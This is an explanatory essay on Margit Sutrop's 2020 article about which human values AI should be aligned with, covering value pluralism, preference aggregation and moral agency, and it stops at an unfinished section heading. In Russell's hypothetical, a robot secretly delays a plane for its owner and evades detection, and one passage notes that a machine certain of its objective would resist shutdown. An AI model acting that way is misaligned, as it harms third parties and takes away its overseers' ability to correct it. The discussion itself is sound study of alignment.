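# Margit Sutrop on which human values AI should be aligned with

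## The article and the problem it addresses

*Challenges of Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values* (2020) is an article by the Estonian philosopher Margit Sutrop about which values, and whose, artificial intelligence (AI) should follow. Sutrop claims that this question is harder than AI developers think, because people value different things and will not agree on what they want. She thinks people may still agree on what they do not want, and that aligning AI with human values should begin there.

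The article appeared in the autumn 2020 issue of *Acta Baltica Historiae et Philosophiae Scientiarum*. It is a work of philosophy, with no experiments or formal model. Sutrop reads proposals by AI researchers and guidelines by public bodies and companies, and examines what concept of value each relies on. She draws her own answer from moral philosophers, mainly Isaiah Berlin, Susan Wolf and John Kekes.

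### Sutrop and the origin of the article

Sutrop has been professor of practical philosophy at the University of Tartu since 2000 and head of its Centre for Ethics since 2001, according to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2020). The university's *Centre for Ethics* staff page still lists her as head in 2026. She also chairs the ethics advisory board of Estonia's centre of excellence in AI, according to the Centre for Ethics in *Workshop on ethics of artificial intelligence took place in Tartu*.

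Sutrop came to AI from other subjects. Her doctorate was on fiction and imagination, and much of her later work dealt with the ethics of genetic databases, biometrics and research. Two projects on her CV are more relevant to the AI article: one on relativism and pluralism about truth, norms and values (2008–2013), and one on the philosophy of disagreement (2014–2019). She had worked on moral disagreement for years when she spoke on "artificial moral agents and value alignment" at a technology conference in Tallinn in November 2017, and the 2020 article applies that work to machines.

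The 2020 article grew out of a talk on the value-alignment problem that Sutrop gave at the Estonian Philosophy Conference in Tallinn in August 2019. Two months later she lectured in Toronto on trust in AI, and that winter the journal *Trames* published her article with the same title as the lecture, *Should We Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (Sutrop, 2019). It criticized the European Commission's new guidelines for trustworthy AI. She objected that nobody had made clear how the expert group chose the values in the guidelines, or what should happen when those values conflict. She added that talk of "ethically aligned" AI ignores real disagreements about ethics. The 2020 article starts from this complaint.

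In the abstract of her Toronto lecture, *Should We Trust Artificial Intelligence?*, Sutrop (2019) asked whether people should stop talking about trustworthy AI and look instead at the accountability of AI and the trustworthiness of the institutions that design and govern it. The alignment article asks what values the machine itself should have and mostly leaves institutions aside. She finished it around the time of a fellowship at the Helsinki Collegium for Advanced Studies, awarded for a project on trust, and she thanks the audience of a seminar there in November 2020, as well as the one in Tallinn.

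### Value alignment and its two challenges

Sutrop defines value alignment as making an AI system pursue only goals and activities that benefit humans or accord with their values. She takes this wording from several groups of AI researchers. Some of them want AI to do only what benefits humans, while others want its objectives to match those of its users. These aims can conflict. If a landlord asks an AI system for a pretext to evict a tenant and the system finds one, it has matched the landlord's objective but has not benefited the tenant.

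Sutrop divides the problem into two challenges, a division she credits to Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind. The technical challenge is how to encode human values in an AI system. Gabriel's examples in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) include how to stop a system from earning its reward in unintended ways, and how to judge the work of a system whose abilities exceed those of its judges. The normative challenge is which values, or whose values, the system should be aligned with. Engineering skill cannot settle normative questions, such as whether liberty matters more than equality.

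Sutrop's article offers rather thin evidence that AI developers underestimate the normative challenge. She quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who hoped in 2015 that machines could find out "what we want, what we really, really want", and she observes that discussions of value alignment had not actively included ethicists. But the distinction she relies on comes from Gabriel, a philosopher on the staff of a leading AI company. He does describe an attitude much like the one that worries her, the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical problem first and society can then load in whatever values it likes. People who believe this may conclude that the philosophical questions can wait, but Gabriel doesn't name anyone who holds the view.

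Gabriel doubts the simple thesis because of how engineers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Some moral theories also involve maximising a quantity. Act utilitarianism, for instance, holds that the right action is the one that creates the greatest happiness for the greatest number of sentient creatures. It seems easier to fit a reward-maximising system to a theory of this kind than to a theory of rights, since rights forbid doing certain things to a person however much others would gain. Kantian theories would require still more, because the system would have to understand what a reason is and be able to test one.

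Suppose, for example, that a family of four uses an AI system to plan dinners. The developer asks each person to score every dish from 0 to 5 and trains the system to pick the dish with the highest total. Three of them give beef stew a 5, but the daughter, a vegetarian on principle, gives it 0. All four give lentil curry a 3, so stew wins by 15 points to 12. If the developer had instead written a rule that nobody gets a dish they object to on principle, curry would have won whatever the scores. By choosing to add up the scores, the developer let three people's tastes outweigh one person's principles, though nobody had asked whether they should.

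The developer could let the daughter give the stew minus 100, but choosing that number is a moral judgement that somebody has to make. Dropping the scores and letting the system learn from the family's past orders does not help either. The system would then treat whatever the family buys as what the family values, including late-night crisps and the tastes of whichever parent does the shopping.

Sutrop discusses a 2016 proposal by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison that an AI system could learn a culture's values from stories. Riedl and Harrison would collect many people's accounts of an ordinary situation, extract the most reliable sequence of events, and reward the system for following it. Sutrop points out that people in stories often break the rules, and the two researchers hope that the most typical behaviour will turn out to be acceptable. So before the system learns any values, their method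 already assumes that what is typical is a fair guide to what is right.

Learning from examples therefore only moves the normative challenge elsewhere. Gabriel asks who the expert would be if a system is to imitate a moral expert, and whether a system that learns from large datasets of human behaviour should learn from people whose conduct is plainly unethical. He claims only that training methods may influence which values developers can encode. He keeps the simple thesis as a design aim, because AI compatible with many moral views would be good, but developers would have to work for it deliberately.

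### The argument in seven steps

Sutrop does not number her argument, and she moves back and forth between its parts. In order, it runs as follows.

1. People hold plural values and disagree morally. Sutrop treats this as a plain fact of everyday life, and it is what makes the normative challenge hard.
2. In alignment research, "value" often means mere preference, that is, an agent's subjective ranking of one thing above another, whether or not the ranking is morally acceptable. Her main example is Russell, who by 2019 had replaced the word "values" with "preferences".
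3. An AI system that satisfies preferences may satisfy immoral ones. Some buyers of a self-driving car might like it to ignore traffic lights and get them home faster.
4. AI therefore needs moral principles. Sutrop goes further and says that it seems dangerous to let AI decide autonomously unless it becomes a moral agent, a being that can understand such principles, act on them and be held responsible.
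5. Pluralism is compatible with objectivism. Pluralism is the view that there are several ultimate values, none of which always overrides the others. Objectivism is the view that some moral answers are right or wrong whatever a person or culture thinks.
6. It is possible to identify wrong answers even where no single right answer exists. Slavery and Nazism are among her examples.
7. Alignment should therefore begin with agreement on what is wrong. Sutrop speaks here of "negative values": what people do not want to lose and do not want to happen.

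In steps 2 to 4, Sutrop argues that developers can't avoid disagreements about values by giving each person what he or she prefers, because some preferences ought not to be met. This argument needs a standard for calling a preference immoral, but step 1 suggests that people disagree about such standards too. Steps 5 and 6 are meant to supply the standard. If they fail, step 4 is also weakened, since nobody could say which principles the AI needs.

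There is also a gap between step 6, which concerns what is true, and step 7, which concerns what people will accept. Someone can be sure that slavery is wrong regardless of what anyone thinks, and still doubt that governments and companies would agree on a list of things AI must never do. Sutrop's wording reflects this difference, perhaps unintentionally. She writes that it "is still possible to identify which answers are wrong", but only that it "may be possible to agree" on what people do not want to happen.

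The word "begin" in step 7 matters because Sutrop offers a starting point. An AI system that avoided every clear wrong would still have to choose among many acceptable actions. Gabriel distinguishes a minimalist conception of alignment, which means tying AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist one, which means looking for the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the world. Sutrop's proposal is close to the minimalist conception. Gabriel thinks people may ultimately have to go beyond it, because a system can be safe and reliable and still be far from what is best.

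### The AI that Sutrop had in view

Sutrop describes the AI of 2020 as a set of narrow systems, each built for one kind of task, such as recognising speech or faces, filtering spam, or driving a car. These systems could not set their own goals or choose the best course of action across different fields. She also discusses two possible future forms of AI. Artificial general intelligence would match or exceed human ability and could find solutions to unfamiliar tasks. Superintelligence, as she defines it, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, would greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. She acknowledges that human-level AI might still be far off and that people might be overhyping progress.

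Sutrop's argument draws on both narrow AI systems and the prospect of more capable ones. The self-driving car in step 3 is a narrow system, and the worry about immoral preferences applies to any product that does what its owner likes. When she discusses negative values, however, she asks what people do not want to happen if AI that matches or exceeds their intellectual capacities becomes possible.

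For timing, Sutrop cites a survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which 352 machine-learning researchers answered in May and June 2016. They expected AI to outperform humans at translating languages by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026, and they gave it a 50% chance of outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years. The dates for single tasks are also based on a 50% chance, which Sutrop's summary does not mention. Opinion varied widely. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at all tasks within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave it 74 years. The respondents also expected that AI would take about 43 years, until roughly 2059, to routinely and autonomously prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, a forecast Sutrop does not quote.

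On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in a language that lets a computer check every step. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several checking programs.

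Sutrop's picture of AI as a set of narrow tools is therefore out of date, but most of her argument does not depend on it. A machine's capability does not affect whether people disagree about values or whether some preferences are immoral. It mainly affects step 7. In 2020 she could present agreement on negative values as preparation for a kind of AI that might arrive later in the century, but there is now much less time to reach that agreement.

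## Values, preferences and moral agency

In steps 2 to 4 of her argument, Sutrop starts with a complaint about the word "value" and ends by demanding that AI have moral principles and perhaps moral agency. The complaint is fair, but whether the rest follows depends on whose preferences the AI serves and who supplies the principles.

### What "value" can stand for

Gabriel treats "value" as a placeholder for six different things that an AI system could follow. Sutrop repeats his list. The table below applies it to an invented case in which the owner of a self-driving car is late for dinner and tells it, "Get me home as fast as you can."

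| What the AI follows | What the car does | Gabriel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Takes her literally and drives flat out | Instructions rarely cover everything a person cares about, as King Midas found |
| Expressed intentions | Works out what she meant, probably "hurry, but within the law" | People sometimes intend foolish or harmful things |
| Revealed preferences | Drives in the way her past choices suggest she likes | People choose things that harm themselves or others, and those who have had little may learn to want little |
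| Informed preferences | Does what she would want if she were rational and knew the risks | A rational, informed person can still want to hurt somebody |
| Interests | Does what is best for her, which includes arriving alive | An act can be in someone's interest and still be wrong, as stealing often is |
| Moral values | Does what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that | Somebody has to choose the values, and there are many reasonable candidates |

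If the owner is reckless enough, any of the first four could make the car run a red light. The fifth could too, if the car were sturdy and only the pedestrian was at risk of getting hurt. Even the sixth doesn't guarantee that the car will stop if the owner may define morality for herself.

*The Value Alignment Problems Problem* (2017), a post on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, had already made Sutrop's objection to the word in similar terms. When its author pressed people in AI on what they meant by "value-aligned", they typically answered "the user's values", which an economist would call preferences.

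The complaint still applies to some research. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, criticize work that treats values as static, for example by representing privacy as a set of preferences fixed in advance. They would rather start from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, in which values form a system and can support or oppose one another, as power and achievement may conflict with benevolence. This is a richer account of what people care about, but it wouldn't remove Sutrop's worry, because it describes what people do value, and someone who values power above benevolence may want very unpleasant things.

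### How a machine might learn values

Sutrop sees giving a machine principles and letting it learn as the two basic approaches to alignment. She thinks researchers have been turning towards learning, and most of the methods she surveys use it.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to each state of the world. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system instead observes a person's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. Gabriel notes that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A man who takes the stairs every morning may like the exercise or may be afraid of lifts, and a machine that guessed wrong would serve him badly if he broke his leg. Behaviour also reveals little about what people want in emergencies, because people are seldom in one.

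Sutrop reports that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) thought only a cooperative version of the method could solve the alignment problem. They describe a game between a human and a robot in which both earn the human's reward, but the robot doesn't know at first what that reward is. Russell explains in his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that, unlike in the original method, the human takes the robot into account when acting and so can try to teach it.

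In the lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2019) gives the example of a woman who values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51 cents. A robot starts with only the information that the two values add up to a dollar. It observes her make two staples, two paperclips or one of each, and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth $1.02. The robot would learn only that she prefers staples. It would average over the possible values, estimate a staple at 75 cents and a paperclip at 25, and make 90 staples, worth $45.90 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets only $1.00, but the robot can infer that she likes both about equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth $50.00. By giving up two cents to teach the robot, she ends with $51.00 rather than $46.92.

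The method helps a machine find out what a person wants, and it would work just as well if she wanted something cruel. It does not determine whether anyone should help her get it.

Sutrop draws her main criticism of reinforcement learning from Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017). They worry about biased data, about whether what a system learns will carry over to new situations, and about norms that extend over time. Handing a neighbour £20 is repaying a debt if you borrowed £20 last week, and giving a present if you didn't. A reward based only on the present scene would be the same in both cases. They add that ethical behaviour depends on intentions and reasons as well as acts. A driver who stops at a red light because a police car is behind him looks the same as one who stops because he cares about pedestrians, and a system that learns from him may learn to watch for police cars.

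Riedl and Harrison's system, which learns from stories, needs many accounts of the same situation because storytellers leave out what seems obvious. It combines them into a "plot graph" of the usual events, then converts the graph into a "trajectory tree" that shows what may come next at each step. The system rewards an agent for taking a next step in the tree and gives it a small punishment for any other action. A robot sent to fetch a library book would learn to go to the desk before leaving, even though walking straight out would be quicker.

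This method partly meets the objection about norms that stretch over time, because the tree records what has already happened. But it does not address reasons. If no storyteller had ever mentioned a reader collapsing in the library, the robot would lose reward for stopping to help.

Berberich and Diepold (2018) draw on Aristotle to ask how to build a machine whose character leads it to act appropriately in any situation. They propose that it learn by imitating virtuous people, as humans have for centuries. They also expect virtues to be stable, so an AI with temperance as part of its character would have no desire to change it.

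Sutrop's one-sentence objection to virtue ethics is that it has a hard time giving reasons for actions, and so "one cannot claim responsibility". This seems too quick, since someone who says "I told her because hiding it would have been dishonest" has given a reason. But it is a good objection to imitation, because a machine could copy honest people without being able to say why lying is wrong.

### Russell's preference for "preferences"

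The approach that Sutrop discusses most is Russell's, which she calls the most influential. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, offers three principles as a guide for AI researchers:

1. A machine should have a single aim, which is to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible.
2. It should start out unsure what people prefer.
3. Its evidence about what they prefer should come, in the end, from how they behave.

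The second principle is meant to keep humans in control. A machine that was certain of its objective would have reason to stop anyone from switching it off, whereas an uncertain machine can treat the attempt as evidence that it is doing something wrong.

Russell earlier wrote about human "values", and he gives several reasons for switching to "preferences". In economics and AI, "value" is a technical term for how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise", but most people take it to mean moral value. They then assume he wants to install his own moral code in machines and ask what gives him the right. He also wants to avoid the impression that machines must learn to solve moral dilemmas. His "preferences" cover everything a person might care about. He asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing a whole future life, and saying which life they would rather have.

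Sutrop reports most of this accurately, but her account departs from the book in two places. She writes that Russell's machines would learn by "observing and emulating our behavior". Russell denies that they would emulate it, and compares them to criminologists, who study crime without becoming criminals. A machine that watched an official take bribes to pay for his children's education would learn that he wants his children to do well, and would look for a harmless way to help. Sutrop also attributes to Russell the view that artificial agents cannot cause more harm than humans when they decide wrongly. He claims only that machines could get most moral dilemmas wrong without catastrophe for humanity.

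### The buyer who wants to ignore traffic lights

Sutrop uses the example of cars to argue against aligning AI with preferences. A designer might ask potential customers whether a car should protect the people inside it or those on the street or, worse, whether they would like a car that ignores traffic lights and gets its owner home quickly and safely. Sutrop doesn't see how an AI that considers only preferences could avoid serving immoral people.

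Sutrop's argument holds against a car that serves only its owner. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) calls this direct alignment and contrasts it with social alignment, in which a system also considers the benefits and burdens for everyone else. The owner can ignore the burden on a pedestrian who has to jump out of the way.

But Russell rejects machines that serve only their owners. In his book, a robot called Robbie discovers that its owner, Harriet, has a meeting with the secretary-general on the evening of her anniversary dinner, so it has the secretary-general's plane delayed. Russell thinks that making Harriet legally liable for what Robbie does wouldn't help much, because a loyal Robbie would avoid getting caught. He concludes that the machine has to consider other people's preferences too, and he starts from the plausible rule of giving everyone's preferences equal weight and maximising the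 sum. Sutrop mentions that he appeals to "the greatest happiness for the greatest numbers", but she doesn't apply this to her car example.

The economist John Harsanyi supplied a mathematical argument for adding preferences up. Suppose that each person's choices are consistent enough for a number, a utility, to represent how much he or she wants each outcome. Suppose also that whenever everyone is indifferent between two outcomes, an agent acting for all of them is indifferent too. Harsanyi proved that the agent must then maximise a weighted sum of the utilities:

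U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the first person's utility and w₁ is the weight it receives. Harsanyi argued separately that an impartial agent should make the weights equal. The proof also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about how the world will turn out. If they don't, the weights have to shift over time towards the people whose predictions come true, which is hard to reconcile with treating people fairly.

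In an invented example, Sutrop's buyer would gain 2 if the car ran the red light, and a pedestrian would lose 10 because the car would hit him. The sum is 2 − 10 = −8, so the car stops against the buyer's wishes. It does so without being programmed to treat running red lights as immoral.

If we also count six onlookers who enjoy seeing people hurt, each of whom gains 2 from the accident, the sum becomes 2 − 10 + 12 = +4, and the car drives on. Here, counting everyone worsens the problem that worries Sutrop.

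Harsanyi's remedy was to ignore preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Russell broadly agrees, and his slides recommend that machines "zero out" such preferences. He models them with a caring factor, C. One person's utility is their own well-being plus C times another person's well-being. C is positive for kind people, zero for selfish ones and negative for nasty ones. Each onlooker in the example has a C of −0.2 towards the pedestrian, so the pedestrian's loss of 10 gives each of them a gain of 2. If C is set to zero, the onlookers gain nothing, the sum returns to −8 and the car stops.

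This deals with the onlookers but not with the buyer, who is in a hurry and has no ill will towards pedestrians. His gain was smaller than the pedestrian's loss, but the combined gains of a larger group of hurried people could exceed it. If six passengers in a minibus each gain 2 by getting home sooner and the pedestrian loses 10, the sum is 12 − 10 = +2, without any malice. Many people would say that the minibus should still stop, because nobody may run a man over to save time, however many people are late.

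Malice is also hard to measure. Russell points out that envy and pride work much like sadism, since an envious person gains when a neighbour loses. Suppose Alice cares about Bob with a factor of 0.6 but also envies him with a factor of −0.4. She will behave just like someone who cares about him with a factor of 0.2 and feels no envy. To delete the envy, a machine would have to distinguish between these two cases. Russell is also unsure whether deleting it would be right, because pride may be essential to self-esteem.

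Leaving some preferences out is a moral judgement. Russell writes that AI researchers should not decide what human preferences should be, but nine pages later he finds it reasonable for designers to put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales of justice". Someone still has to decide which preferences don't count, even if, as Russell could reply, people remain free to want what they like and the machine just isn't used to help them get it. His later essay lists "the preferences of evil individuals" among the open problems.

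Russell relied on a moral principle again when he answered an article by Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine *Noema*. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels quotes him as saying that if another person's religious belief requires killing you, your right to life trumps that belief "every time". A sum of preferences can't guarantee this, because the preferences of enough believers could outweigh yours. To guarantee it, a designer would have to limit how much such beliefs count or forbid the killing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) contends that even people who accept Harsanyi's sum as an ideal may often do better in practice with other ways of combining preferences. Tzeng and Dignum, too, regard how to combine people's values as a normative question as well as a matter of optimisation.

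Sutrop's third step needs correcting, because an AI system that follows preferences can still refuse many immoral requests if it takes into account the people it might hurt. But her conclusion that preferences aren't enough is still sound, and Russell's own exceptions support it.

### Whether AI must become a moral agent

In step 4, Sutrop asks for more than a list of excluded preferences. An AI should refuse immoral actions, and she thinks that to do so it must be able to tell moral actions from immoral ones, decide when a principle applies and rank values in different contexts. Even a good rule like "stop at red" has exceptions, such as when a car must edge over the line to let an ambulance behind it pass.

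She then says that it seems dangerous to let AI decide autonomously unless it becomes a moral agent. For what this involves she quotes four criteria from Amitai Etzioni and Oren Etzioni (2018):

- self-consciousness, including awareness of the alternative courses open to the agent;
- awareness that the agent can affect the situation;
- the ability to understand the moral principles relevant to a choice;
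- a motive to act morally, which on their account involves having passions.

Some scholars, they add, also require a will or intention.

A machine can refuse an immoral request without meeting all the criteria for moral agency. Some cars have a breath-testing device that stops a drunk driver from starting the engine, and the device meets none of the criteria. Chatbots are a harder case because they have to interpret what people ask. AI companies train them to refuse requests for things like bomb-making instructions, and they often do, although users keep finding ways round the refusals. Nobody has shown that these systems are self-conscious or have a moral motive. To refuse well, a machine needs to predict the effects of its actions and recognise when a principle applies. These abilities resemble the second and third criteria, but a machine might have them without being aware of anything.

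Meeting all four criteria would not make a machine safe either. Human drivers meet them, and some still run red lights. A motive to act morally has to compete with other motives, and a machine with passions of its own might have more competing motives. Russell's machines are designed only to satisfy human preferences. He also sees little sense in building virtuous machines if the results would be bad for people, given that there is no evidence that machines are self-aware. He concludes that designers should concentrate on consequences. Sutrop also starts from machines' lack of self-awareness, but concludes that they shouldn't decide alone.

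Her view is more persuasive where nobody can foresee the situation or step in. Gabriel makes the related point that a powerful system may act too fast for people to direct it continuously, and would then need a more robust capacity for moral decisions. Sutrop mentions weapons that choose their own targets. If such a weapon kills the wrong person, the quality of its software doesn't determine who must answer for the death. A machine that isn't a moral agent can't be responsible, so the people who built or deployed it must be.

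Gabriel suggests a less demanding way to limit what machines do. An AI could follow its user's directions within fixed moral constraints, such as John Stuart Mill's principle that people may act as they wish unless they harm others. A self-driving car would then take its owner wherever she liked but stop at red lights. It would need some grasp of what counts as harm, but it would not need to have passions.

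Sutrop says that AI shouldn't decide autonomously unless it is a moral agent. People could meet this condition by limiting AI's autonomy, so it doesn't require anyone to build moral agents. In her conclusion, she drops the demand for moral agency and asks only that people "compel" AI to follow moral principles or obtain moral values.

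## Value pluralism and the question of whose values count

If AI has to follow moral principles, somebody must choose them, but people disagree about morality. In step 5, Sutrop tries to show that this disagreement does not make every answer as good as any other. She wants an objective standard that still allows many ways of living.

### Plural values and absolute values

Sutrop objects that three sets of guidelines from 2019 ask for respect for different values and also for shared principles or norms, without necessarily explaining how the two fit together. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* ask AI systems to respect "the plurality of values and choices of individuals". But the expert group that wrote them also held that some rights and principles, such as human dignity, are absolute, so nobody may trade them off against anything else. In IBM's design manual,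 *Value alignment* tells designers to be sensitive to a wide range of cultural values and then appeals to a "common core of universal principles". The IEEE, an international association of engineers, wants designers to be mindful of ethical differences between cultures while respecting widely held international legal norms.

Sutrop's objection applies best to the Commission's guidelines. The expert group accepted that values can conflict, as in predictive policing, which may reduce crime but takes away some of people's liberty and privacy. It told practitioners to settle such conflicts by reasoned reflection. The group exempted dignity from this weighing, and Sutrop asks why. IBM's passage is vaguer, naming no absolute value and describing the universal principles only as "a cooperative phenomenon".

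In a passage headed *A/IS culture and context* (A/IS stands for autonomous and intelligent systems), the IEEE explains how the two demands fit together in practice. Designers first identify the norms of the community that will use the system. Universal human rights then limit which of those norms they may build in. A hospital robot could follow a local custom about which relative hears a diagnosis first, but not a custom of refusing to treat women. The IEEE gives human rights priority over custom here without explaining why.

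Sutrop thinks people get stuck here because of two mistakes, which she takes from a 2019 blog post by Zimmermann and Zevenbergen on seven "traps" for AI ethics. The first is to infer from widespread moral disagreement that nothing is objectively right or wrong. The second is to assume that if relativism is false, every moral question must have one right answer, so a team that still disagrees has failed. Zimmermann and Zevenbergen call the second mistake the "value alignment trap", but by alignment they mean an organisation's staff converging on a single answer.

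Several answers can be reasonable while others are wrong. In medicine, for example, there may be several reasonable treatments for a bad back, but drinking bleach isn't one of them. People make both mistakes when they assume that either one answer is right or none is wrong. Sutrop tries to explain what makes some courses of action wrong, whereas Zimmermann and Zevenbergen say only that it is often possible to identify some as clearly wrong.

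### One dilemma, four views

Sutrop mentions liberty and equality as values that can conflict. Suppose a city uses an AI system to assign children to schools. The city could let parents choose freely, which favours those who can afford to live near a good school or drive to one. Or it could hold a lottery, which gives every child the same chance but takes the choice away from parents. Someone proposes a third rule, which bars immigrants' children from the best schools.

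| View | What makes a rule right | Free choice or lottery? | Barring immigrants' children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativism | The culture or society | Whichever the society favours | Right in a society that approves of it |
| Subjectivism | The individual | Choice for one parent, the lottery for another | Right for anyone who approves of it |
| Monism | One supreme value or principle | Whichever the principle favours, such as the one that creates more happiness | Wrong if the principle condemns it |
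| Sutrop's pluralism | Several values, none of which always comes first | There may be no single right answer | Wrong, whoever approves of it |

Objectivism isn't a fifth rival, because both monists and pluralists can be objectivists. They differ over how many ultimate values there are.

In *Pluralism in AI Value Alignment*, Parris Haynes and Phillip Honenberger (2025) set out an argument that pluralism still collapses into relativism. On this argument, if several incompatible values are equally correct, ethics has no single truth, only a variety of perspectives. But accepting that several values are correct does not mean accepting that all of them are. Pluralists can reject an answer without knowing which of the remaining answers is best, as some invented scores illustrate.

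Give each plan a score out of 10 for liberty and another for equality. Free choice gets 9 and 3, and the lottery gets 3 and 9. A plan in which officials give the best places to their friends' children gets 2 and 1. If w is the weight a person puts on liberty, from 0 to 1, each plan's total is:

total = w × liberty + (1 − w) × equality

Free choice wins if w is above ½, and the lottery wins if w is below ½. The officials' plan loses at every value of w, so people who will never agree about liberty and equality can still agree to reject it.

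The rule against immigrants' children is harder to dismiss. It might leave everyone else with more schools to choose from, and someone might score it 10 for liberty and 0 for equality. Anyone who gave liberty more than three quarters of the weight would then rank the rule above free choice. A pluralist who says the rule is wrong whatever weights the two values are given needs a further reason. Sutrop looks for one in the work of Wolf, Berlin and Kekes.

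### Where the limits come from

In a 1992 article that Sutrop cites, Susan Wolf finds pluralism at two levels. The first is within a moral system, where someone has to decide whether liberty or equality matters more, and there may be no right answer. The second is the choice between whole systems, such as Kantianism, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Careful assessment might show that these systems are incommensurably good, meaning that no common scale measures them all, so none is better than the others and they aren't equal either.

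The second level matters to anyone who designs a machine. Suppose a man with dementia asks a care robot when his wife, who died two years ago, will be home. A utilitarian robot might say "later" to spare him grief, while a Kantian robot wouldn't lie to him. Each ethical theory gives a clear answer, but Wolf argues that there may be no neutral way to choose between them.

Wolf presents this as a possibility, but Sutrop goes further and writes that one can live a moral life according to all these theories. She may be right, but most utilitarians and Kantians are monists who think the other side is mistaken. A pluralist has to say that both can live well while being wrong about why. Wolf's two levels also set no limit on which moral systems qualify, so a pluralist needs some other way to exclude a racist one.

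Sutrop draws on Isaiah Berlin to set a limit on value pluralism. Her article dates his essay "The Pursuit of the Ideal" to 1947, but he gave it as a lecture in 1988. Berlin thought that people may seek many different ends and still be rational and able to understand one another. In his view, people can condemn the values of another age or culture, but must first imagine living by them. He held that human ends are many but finite, because they must stay "within the human horizon".

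This shows why pluralism need not mean that everything is acceptable. But the horizon seems to limit what people can understand, and Sutrop needs a limit on what they may do. We can easily understand a slave owner who wants cheap cotton or a man who wants revenge. Sutrop says that people who defend such things often want to keep their power or fail to imagine themselves in the victim's place. This explanation of why they get morality wrong assumes that they do get it wrong.

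Sutrop finds a firmer standard in John Kekes's *The Morality of Pluralism* (1993). Kekes distinguishes primary values, which every good life requires, from secondary values, which count as good only within a tradition or a conception of life. Primary values come from needs and capacities that all humans share, and they include goods of the self, intimacy and social order. Some secondary values are local forms of primary ones; for example, sexual customs are forms of intimacy. Others, such as the enjoyment of painting, are new goods that become possible once people have met basic needs like food and shelter.

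In Kekes's example, everyone regards killing as an evil, but which killings count as murder may depend on the context. One society might treat a death in a duel as murder and another as an honourable risk that both men accepted. A relativist could only point out this difference, but Kekes can add that both societies need some rule against killing, because nobody can live well in constant fear of death.

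Sutrop objects that Kekes is less of a pluralist than he thinks. Kekes says there is no authoritative way to settle conflicts between values, but he also advises people to trace conflicting secondary values back to the primary ones behind them. In her view, this makes human nature an overriding principle, much as happiness is for utilitarians and the categorical imperative is for Kantians. She still counts him as a pluralist because he accepts several ultimate values that can be equally justified.

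Sutrop can't quite hold both that human nature ranks all values and that Kekes is a pluralist. If human nature ranked them, the primary values would not be ultimate and Kekes would be a monist. The better defence is that human nature is the source of the primary values but does not rank them. In an epidemic, for example, a care home manager may have to choose between letting residents see their families and protecting them from infection. People need both company and health, and the manager can't work out which should take priority from the fact that both are human needs.

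### From shared needs to duties

Even if everyone shares certain needs, it doesn't follow that anyone has a duty to meet other people's. I need at least one working kidney, and so does a stranger whose kidneys have failed, but few people think I must give him one of mine. Gabriel makes a similar point about groups. Punishing an innocent person to prevent violence might be in a society's collective interest and still be wrong.

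Sutrop tries to close this gap by appealing to the purpose of morality, which she writes is to regulate life in society so that people can live together peacefully and satisfy their various needs. A moral code that leaves people's basic needs unmet would then fail to serve that purpose.

But a slave society can be orderly for centuries and meet the needs of everyone it counts as a member. To condemn it, Sutrop has to say that morality must serve the slaves as well. She speaks of needs "which we all share", but slaves' need for freedom from violence doesn't by itself show that their needs count as much as their owners'. The claim that they count equally is a moral premise, and she doesn't argue for it.

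A pluralist could reply that every moral theory has to start from some moral premise, and that this one is hard to reject honestly. Defenders of slavery often claimed that slaves felt less or were fit for nothing else. Once it is clear that slaves have the same needs as their owners, anyone who still ignores those needs must find another reason for treating them differently. This puts the burden of justification on the person who wants to leave somebody out, though it doesn't prove that there is a duty. It also fits Kekes's primary values better than a duty to meet every need of every stranger, which would deprive people of much of what makes their own lives good.

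The appeal to morality's function creates another difficulty. If morality exists to satisfy needs, people could rank moral systems by how many needs each satisfies. Sutrop would then have a single supreme standard and so would return to monism.

Sutrop's best reply is to treat morality's function as a minimum requirement. The requirement that a bridge carry its traffic rules out some designs, but it doesn't decide between an arch and a suspension bridge. Similarly, a moral code must let people live in peace and meet their basic needs, and several codes may do so. Her list of needs also ranges from the physiological to the cultural and intellectual. If a society must choose between a clinic and a library, the fact that people need both doesn't settle which should come first. She would be a monist only if she told the society to add up the needs and choose the largest total.

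Step 5 holds in this weaker form. Pluralism and objectivism are compatible, because there can be an objective minimum and more than one acceptable way of meeting it. Sutrop argues less convincingly that her particular minimum is binding. She writes that people can identify wrong answers "as long as we share our expectations of morality", but a relativist would ask what happens when people don't share those expectations.

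### Who gets to choose

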